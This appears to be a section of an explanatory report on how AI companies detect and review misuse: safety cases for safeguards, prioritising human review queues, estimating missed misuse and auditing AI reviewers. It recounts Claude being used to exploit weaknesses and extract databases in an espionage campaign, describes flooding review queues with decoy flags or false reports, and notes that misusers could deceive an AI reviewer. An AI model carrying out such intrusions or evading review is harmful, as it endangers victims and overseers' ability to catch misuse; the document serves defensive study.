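Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Ten days may be quick for an investigation of this size, but Claude took only one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness in one example, and two to six hours to extract and sort a database in another. Anthropic's account gives no start date, so the time between the first harmful request and detection is unknown.

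Anthropic then improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Those changes could help against similar campaigns, but the same operators may avoid the pattern that exposed them.

### What published cases leave out

Threat reports cover only misuse that a company caught and chose to publish. If a company catches 80 of 100 careless operators and 10 of 100 skilled ones, 89% of its cases will involve careless operators, and readers could wrongly conclude that most misusers make obvious mistakes. Accounts of banned users who return have a similar bias, because the company can report only those it recognises.

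Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which made up less than 0.1% of Anthropic's bans in that period. They rated 33% of these accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of that period and 56% in the second.

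Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Suppose there were always 300 riskier users and 400 less risky ones, and Anthropic always caught half of the less risky group. If it caught a third of the riskier group at first and 85% later, riskier users' share of the cases it caught would rise from 33% to 56% even if the population stayed the same. But Guru and colleagues have some evidence of a real change, since more people asked for help with work inside networks they had apparently already entered.

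Their study also shows why a simple count of suspicious techniques can mislead. The number of techniques was only weakly correlated with the risk score, at 0.27. The espionage group received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk users. Unlike those users, it had software that linked the techniques into a largely automatic operation. Anthropic has since begun to develop signals for automated sequences of actions.

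### Measuring safeguards by the delay they cause

A company can also test its safeguards before misusers do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could do this. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a chosen level. The paper's safety case concerns novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

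In the main test, experts write a set of harmful requests, and paid testers try to get useful answers despite the safeguards. The developer records how long each successful answer takes. When it would have banned a tester, it tells them so but lets them continue, because repeated bans would interrupt the test and make the results erratic. It then adds the time a misuser would need to get a new account to the recorded time. A separate team estimates this delay by trying to get around identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that testers can't use.

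Bans and refusals can be compared by how long they delay a misuser. If each of 50 attempts has a 5% chance of leading to a ban, a persistent misuser will lose 2.5 accounts on average. If each account takes two days to replace, bans add five days in total. Strong identity checks that raise the replacement time to 30 days would increase that delay to 75 days.

The developer then estimates how the delay affects the chance of success. Suppose a person makes Q requests a day and needs r answers, and the safeguards add E(r) days. Clymer and colleagues assume that:

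chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance after r/Q days without them

For example, someone who gets three answers a day without safeguards needs 20 days to get 60 answers. If the safeguards add 40 days, that person has to work for 60 days to reach the same chance of success, and many people will give up before then.

The next table applies this to ten invented attempts a year. Half of the people give up after 60 days and half after 180, and safeguards triple the time needed. A person using the unprotected assistant has a 5% chance of success after 20 days.

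| Situation | Success within 60 days | Success within 180 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 2% | 8% | 0.5 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20% | 40% | 3 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 5% | 20% | 1.25 |

With safeguards, the assistant adds 0.75 successful misuse attempts a year instead of 2.5. The developer multiplies the lower number by the expected damage per success to get the added risk, which it compares with its limit. This risk is relative to a world without the assistant, so it doesn't account for people who would switch to another company's model.

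Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to weaken after release, so in their plan testers keep working and the developer promises to respond within a month if the estimated risk approaches the limit. In one simulation, a method that defeats all the safeguards suddenly becomes available. Risk takes three months to exceed the limit, which gives the developer enough time to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

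Both time periods are examples, not measurements of a real company. The simulation assumes that the new method doesn't attract more misusers, and experts have to estimate many of the other inputs. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model and say it doesn't suit harms that take only a few requests or can happen within days. The espionage campaign illustrates this limit, because a response within a month would satisfy the developer's promise even though an attacker could have stolen several databases on the first day.

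### Attacks on the review queue

Misusers could also try to overload human reviewers by sending many harmless messages that trigger flags, or by organising false reports, so that real cases wait longer. This could work because human review is slow and hard to scale, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this against an AI company.

In the running example, 80 reviewers on duty around the clock can read about 11,500 cases a day and normally receive about 10,900. An attacker who used 200 accounts to trigger 50 flags each per day would add 10,000 cases a day. The backlog would grow by about 9,300 cases a day and reach nearly six days' work after a week.

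Limiting each account to one open case would reduce the attacker's cases from 10,000 to 200, which the existing team could handle. The company should add later flags to the open case instead of discarding them, and a more serious flag should raise the case's priority. Otherwise a trivial flag could hide a dangerous one. An attacker with 10,000 accounts could still get around the limit, but linking accounts would reduce the number of cases, and identity checks would make the accounts more expensive.

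Reviewing the highest-scoring flags first protects the queue from ordinary surges but may fail against decoys. If all 10,000 decoys scored higher than the normal flags, reviewers would have time for only about 1,500 normal flags a day. Choosing flags at random would give each real case a 55% chance of review. A company could spend most of its review time on the highest-scoring flags and the rest on flags chosen at random, so that an attacker could not fill every review slot with decoys.

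False reports can harm the reported user as well as the queue. If 500 people report the same innocent user, a system that counts reports might treat them as 500 pieces of evidence and ban the account. Reviewers should handle the reports as one case and look for evidence in the user's conversations, because people who coordinate their reports may not have seen the conduct they describe.

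## Allocating limited human attention

A review team with more flags than it can read has to choose which queue gets the next minute. The rule for ordering cases within a queue, by expected harm averted per minute of review, also works for choosing between queues:

value per minute = precision × harm averted per real case / minutes per case

The table applies the rule to three invented queues. Each queue's weight is the harm a review averts when a case is real, so stopping one weapons case counts as much as stopping 250 frauds.

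| Queue | Precision | Weight | Minutes per case | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Fraud | 60% | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Harassment | 10% | 20 | 5 | 0.4 |

The weapons queue comes first, although 49 of every 50 cases in it are false alarms. It may not stay first for long, because reviewers read the highest-scoring cases first and precision falls as they work down the ranking. They should switch to the fraud queue once the next weapons case has less than a 1.6% chance of being real. At 1.6%, a weapons case is worth 0.8 a minute, the same as a fraud case. By the time the chance falls to 0.5%, a weapons case is worth only 0.25 a minute, less than a case in either of the other queues.

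Suppose the company has 40 hours of review time a day. Each queue holds 20 hours of cases at the precision shown above, and the weapons queue holds another 20 hours of cases at 0.5% precision.

| Policy | How staff spend the 40 hours | Real cases found | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most severe queue first | Weapons only | 1.5 | 1,500 |
| Most confirmed cases first | Fraud and harassment | 264 | 1,440 |
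| Highest value per minute | Weapons, then fraud | 241 | 2,160 |

Both simpler policies prevent about a third less harm. A manager who judged the team by its number of confirmed violations would choose the policy that prevents the least harm.

Facebook has used a similar measure. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the company's simulator for planning human review, which estimates a "review value" from the bad experiences a review prevents and the effort it takes. The paper compares two ways of allocating reviewers' time across 51 simulated queues in three groups: a strict ranking of the groups and a fixed split between them. The strict ranking produced more value when capacity was low, but the split did better when capacity was higher, apparently because reviewers sooner reached a valuable group that the ranking had put last. This is partly a warning about ranking whole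 queues by importance instead of by the value of their next case. The data were simulated and the published charts don't show the actual values, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Moving staff also affects delays. In another of the team's simulations, giving one office an extra queue raised its utilisation from 96.4% to 99.6% and the average time to a decision from about three minutes to 22 minutes.

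### How much depends on the weights

The weights are the least certain numbers in the calculation. Fraud would rank above weapons if the weapons weight fell below 800, or if the fraud weight rose from 4 to more than 5. But the order of these two queues doesn't affect which cases get reviewed, because 40 hours is enough for staff to finish the best 20 hours of cases in each. This allocation remains the best for any weapons weight between 400 and 3,200. Below 400, harassment cases would replace weapons cases, and above 3,200, the weapons queue would take all 40 hours.

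Two managers could therefore choose weights that differ by a factor of eight and still set the same schedule for the day. But disagreements about catastrophes can be much larger. With a weight of one million, reviewers would read weapons flags down to a precision of 0.0016% before opening any fraud cases.

Precision can be just as uncertain. If reviewers have confirmed two of the last 100 weapons cases, the true precision is probably between 0.2% and 7%, so the queue's value could be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.5 a minute. Reviewing more cases would narrow that range, but it wouldn't show how bad a weapons attack is compared with a fraud.

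The value of reviewing a case also depends on how easily a reviewer can act on it. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong. They compared a queue ranked only by the risk of error with one that also considered how serious an error was and how easily a reviewer could correct it. When there was time to review only a fifth of the answers, almost all the answers selected from either queue were wrong. But the queue ranked only by risk yielded about 43 errors that a reviewer could correct using the available evidence, compared with about 102 from the other queue.

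The value ranking also left more severe errors unreviewed. In a detailed breakdown, it reviewed none of the answers that overstated the scope of a claim, because Park and colleagues had assumed that these were hard to fix. A company using the same approach could neglect its worst cases because they take a long time to investigate. The ranking's advantage survived every random change of up to 0.1 in the assumed scores for ease of correction, which run from 0 to 1, and 84% of changes of up to 0.3. The errors were artificial, and no human reviewers took part.

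Park and colleagues also point out that ranking cases by value per minute of review is only an approximation when cases take different amounts of time. A reviewer with 15 minutes left in a shift can finish five fraud cases but not a 20-minute weapons case, even if the weapons case ranks higher.

The value of reviewing a case can also change while it waits. The cμ rule from queueing theory ranks cases by the harm each minute of waiting causes (c) multiplied by the rate at which staff complete such cases (μ). If staff will eventually read everything, the harm caused by waiting should decide the order. A fraud in progress may then come before a more serious plan that is months from completion.

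Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025) show in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* that it can be better to wait for more information before reviewing a post. In their example, a reviewer can handle one post per period. A text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. A video does 3 units in the first period and then, with equal probability, either nothing more or 6 units in each of the next four. The video's expected harm is 15 units, compared with 10 for the text, so the usual rules put it first. But reviewing the text first is better, because after one period half of the videos turn out to need no review.

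A method based on this idea saved 11% to 20% of reviewers' hours in simulations that used real viewing figures from YouTube and invented probabilities of a violation. An AI company could similarly wait a day before reviewing an account with one ambiguous fraud flag, to see what the user does next, but it shouldn't wait to review a possible plan for violence.

### Why some time should go to cases that look unimportant

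A team that always read the most valuable flag would neglect the work needed to check whether the company's other decisions are right. For example, planted cases have no value under the formula because the company already knows the answer, but they measure how much misuse the reviewers miss.

Appeals correct harm the company has caused. If an appeal takes ten minutes and restoring a wrongly banned account has a weight of 40, appeals are worth about 0.42 a minute at Anthropic's recent success rate of 10.6%. That is slightly more than harassment cases, but with a weight of 20, appeals would rank last. Many people would say a company owes a hearing to anyone it punishes, regardless of the value per minute, which is a reason to reserve time for appeals instead of making them compete with other queues.

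Random samples matter because a company learns only from the cases its staff read. If 5% of a type of conversation is misuse, there is a 77% chance that the first five that reviewers read are all innocent. If the system then treats this type as safe and stops escalating it, then without random samples nobody will read the cases that would show the mistake.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an AI model is unreliable on a type of question until human experts have checked enough of its answers to show otherwise. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) instead adds a small queue for posts that are worth reviewing mainly because the system can learn from them. Reviewers give this queue priority, but it can hold only one post at a time, so it can't use up their capacity.

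### Estimating how much misuse the pipeline missed

The two-stage cascade in the running example catches 855 of the 1,000 harmful conversations each day. The other 145 are among the almost 100 million conversations it clears, so about one in 690,000 cleared conversations is harmful. At ten minutes per conversation, reviewers who read cleared conversations at random would need about 115,000 hours on average to find a harmful one.

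Finding nothing still provides some information. If a share p of cleared conversations is misuse, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is compatible with an empty sample at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if reviewers read 3,000 cleared conversations and find no misuse, the rate of misuse in cleared traffic is probably below 0.1%. That limit would be reassuring for a common violation but is almost useless for serious misuse, because 0.1% of the cleared traffic is 100,000 conversations a day, 100 times the service's total for serious misuse. To show that the cascade misses no more than about 145 of these conversations a day, reviewers would have to read roughly two million cleared conversations without finding any misuse.

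Sampling near the threshold is much more efficient because missed cases are more concentrated there. Stage two wrongly cleared 95 of the 145 missed cases, and those 95 are among only about 990,000 conversations that stage one had flagged. The next table also assumes that 60 of the 95 are in the highest-scoring tenth of these conversations.

| Where reviewers look | Conversations | Missed cases | Conversations read per missed case |
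|---|---|---|---|
| Just below stage two's threshold | 99,000 | 60 | 1,650 |
| Other conversations cleared by stage two | 891,000 | 35 | 25,500 |
| Conversations cleared by stage one | 99 million | 50 | 2 million |

A company can use stratified sampling, which means sampling each group of conversations at a different rate and then scaling up the results. If reviewers read 3,300 of the 99,000 conversations just below the threshold and found two real cases, each would represent 30, and the estimate would be 60. The review would take 550 hours. With only two cases found, the true number could be anywhere from about 7 to 217.

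*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes stratified sampling for the recall figures in platforms' reports. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people still judge every sampled item. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a variant that gives riskier items a higher chance of selection and reduces their weight in the estimate to compensate. If sampling concentrates too heavily on the highest scores, a few unusual items can dominate the estimate.

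Even good sampling may find too few cases. To measure an AI scanner's recall, researchers in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed to have people grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their recall estimates had wide margins of error.

The 50 cases that stage one cleared are the hardest to find. One option is to run the stronger stage-two model on a random sample of the traffic stage one cleared and have people read what it flags. If the model recognised 90% of the missed cases and wrongly flagged 0.09% of the innocent conversations, reviewers would find one real case for every 2,000 conversations they read. Finding each case would take about 330 hours, compared with 330,000 for reading at random. The resulting estimate of missed misuse would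 still leave out any that neither model can recognise.

### Learning to defer

The value-per-minute rule assumes that nothing happens to a flag until a person reads it. In practice, software could also act alone. If H is the harm of ignoring real misuse and w is the harm of punishing an innocent user, the company expects to lose pH by ignoring a flag and (1 − p)w by acting on it automatically, where p is the probability of misuse. It would choose the smaller loss, so that is the most a review can save:

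value of a review per minute = the smaller of pH and (1 − p)w / minutes per case

With a weight of 40 for a wrongful ban, reviewing the fraud queue is still worth 0.8 a minute at 60% precision, because banning everyone in it would do more harm than ignoring it. At 99% precision, the simple rule would value review at 1.3 a minute. But software could then ban these accounts with few mistakes, so human review would be worth only 0.13 a minute. Human attention is most useful where software is likely to be wrong or where a mistake would do serious harm.

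In research on "learning to defer", a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person, based on how likely each is to be right. Early methods often ignored workload and could send every difficult case to the best expert.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for assigning possible fraud cases while keeping each person's workload within a set limit. One model estimates the probability that a case is fraud. Another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that case correctly, and it can be trained on past cases that only one analyst reviewed. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to minimise the expected cost of errors within the workload limits.

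The study tested the method on a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model selected suspicious applications, which were divided among nine simulated analysts and a classifier. The table shows weighted errors per 100 alerts at the study's middle setting, where a missed fraud counts as 1 and a wrongly rejected application counts as 0.057.

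| False-positive rate of the alert model | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Earlier deferral method | Alves and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 15% | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |

Across six scenarios, the new method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and clearly beat the earlier deferral method in five. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment. The simulated analysts made mistakes that depended on the details of each case, but they didn't get tired or change their habits, so the reduction with real reviewers could differ.

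Alves and colleagues warn that such a system could give the best analyst the hardest cases and make that person's record look poor. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and keep the system's estimates up to date.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) show in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* that the best policy subtracts a "shadow price" from each decision-maker's expected accuracy and assigns the task to whoever has the highest result. A decision-maker's shadow price rises when they are in heavy demand. In the three-queue example, an extra minute of review is worth 0.4 because it would go to a harassment case, the most valuable case left unread. Any new use of staff time must therefore be worth more than 0.4 per minute.

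Wu and colleagues tested their method on bank marketing data, exam questions, medical images and noisy photographs split between a person and an image classifier. Assigning tasks by expertise beat random assignment at the same workloads on every dataset. For the medical images, they used two classifiers trained at different hospitals. With the work split equally, the combined error rate was about 23%, compared with an optimistic 16% for a system that was given each classifier's strengths in advance and had no quotas. The method receives the right answer after each decision, but a company may never find out whether a banned user was planning an attack.

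The method of Saketos and colleagues also accounts for the delay each escalated case causes for later ones, so it escalates less when the queue is long. In their tests on mathematical and medical questions, ignoring the queue led to worse decisions once experts couldn't keep up. Their model assumes that experts are always right, which is unrealistic for reviewers looking for rare misuse. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting a person's expected accuracy depend on how many cases they have already judged. It also sets a minimum and a maximum workload.

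The test closest to misuse review is in *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), where Bachar, Levi and colleagues trained a small model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong. The small model uses the probabilities the language model assigns to possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether it flags too little evidence or an unclear policy. Cases with too little evidence can go to senior reviewers, and an unclear policy may need rewriting.

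On 1,680 texts from an OpenAI moderation dataset, the predictor cut the cost of errors and reviews for GPT-4o-mini to $38, from $132 with the best simple measure of confidence. Escalating nothing would have cost $127, slightly less than escalating on simple confidence. The predictor also reduced escalations from 331 to 148. Results on 1,500 short videos were mixed, and for two of the open models the predictor did no better than a simple confidence measure.

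These savings may not carry over to serious misuse. About one in six of the language model's decisions in the text test was wrong, and Bachar and colleagues set the penalty for a review at 64% of the penalty for a mistake. Missing a plan for an attack would be far worse than doing a review, so a company would escalate many more cautiously worded cases. The models Bachar and colleagues tested are also well behind those of late 2026.

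### Severity or volume

One case for reading the most severe cases first is that a single missed attack can outweigh thousands of frauds. Others favor putting high-volume harms first because fraud victims are certain to exist, while reviewers can only guess how much weight to give a rare catastrophe, and most of the people under suspicion are innocent. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of volunteer Reddit moderators, some put urgent reports first, while others thought it mattered most to clear every item, in whatever order.

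Enforcement doesn't automatically concentrate on the worst cases. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* followed a large sample of tweets from one day in September 2022. Five months later, only about 20% of the hateful tweets were gone, and violent ones were no more likely to be gone than the rest. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets. The study could detect only large differences by severity, and users may have deleted some of the missing tweets themselves.

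Evidence that reviewers of severe cases often prevent harm, such as police confirmation that referrals had stopped real plots, would support putting severity first. If confirmed severe cases almost never led to harm that a reviewer could prevent, more time should go to common harms. A company could also measure how precision changes down the ranking of its severe queue, since in the three-queue example, weapons flags should be read before fraud flags only while their precision is above 1.6%. Until the company has that evidence, reserving a minimum share of time for each queue protects against a badly wrong weight, though it somewhat reduces the expected harm averted.

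### Which decisions need a person

Some people argue that a person should confirm every serious sanction before it takes effect, because a wrongful ban does harm immediately and many innocent users never appeal. Others argue that software can apply simple rules reliably, so people should review only the decisions that users contest. At Anthropic, confirming every ban would also take far more staff than reviewing every appeal.

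Whether staff should confirm every ban depends on how many bans are wrongful, which nobody outside Anthropic knows. If only the 42,000 bans that Anthropic overturned in the first half of 2026 were wrongful, confirming every ban would be worth about 0.015 a minute, with the same weight of 40 for a wrongful ban, far below the 0.4 that staff could achieve on harassment. If 1.2 million were wrongful, it would be worth 0.42, slightly more than the work on harassment. A random audit of bans could show which figure is closer to the truth.

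Whether a person needs to confirm a decision can depend on the sanction. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of research, describes an approach in which models decide easy cases quickly and give human experts reasons to consider in hard ones, such as those with ambiguous intent. It also matters whether a mistake can be undone, since a company can restore an account it closed for automated sign-ups but can't undo a police visit. That favours having a person confirm every referral to the police and every ban for suspected violence, even if software is usually right about them.

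### More reviewers or AI reviewers

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* argues for more human moderators. None of the classifiers it tested could remove most hateful tweets without also removing many innocent ones, but the best ranked tweets well enough that about half of the hateful ones scored in the top 3.2%. In a simulation where moderators read the highest-ranked tweets, those employed at reported staffing levels prevented about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. Preventing 80% of exposure to hate in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The researchers conclude that software should rank cases for people to decide.

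This evidence is weaker for AI companies. About 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, which makes hate speech about 290 times as common as serious misuse in the running example, so reviewers find more of it per hour of reading. GPT-5.1, the strongest model tested, received no examples to learn from, and newer models may do much better. People also disagree about what counts as hate speech, so some of the software's apparent errors may be matters of judgement.

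The alternative is to let AI models review most flags and have people audit their decisions. Suppose an AI reviewer handles the cascade's 10,900 daily flags and clears about 10,000. If people audit 300 of the cleared cases and find no mistakes, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1%, so the AI reviewer could still be missing about 100 of the 855 misuse cases each day. Finding no mistakes in 3,000 cleared cases would lower that limit to about ten. Three reviewers who together read 100 cases a day could finish the larger audit in a month, while reading every flag would take 300 people.

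A slow audit works only if the AI reviewer's performance is stable. If misusers found a way to deceive the AI reviewer, auditors checking 100 cases a day might not notice for weeks. The audit also depends on people recognising misuse that the AI reviewer has already cleared, perhaps with a persuasive explanation.

To compare people and AI reviewers fairly, the company would give both the same planted cases, at a realistic frequency, and hide each group's answers from the other. If people caught cases that the AI reviewers missed, especially new kinds of misuse, that would be a reason to hire more people. If the AI reviewers caught nearly everything that people caught and rarely made the same mistakes as the earlier classifiers, the company could safely move more of its staff from reading flags to auditing.
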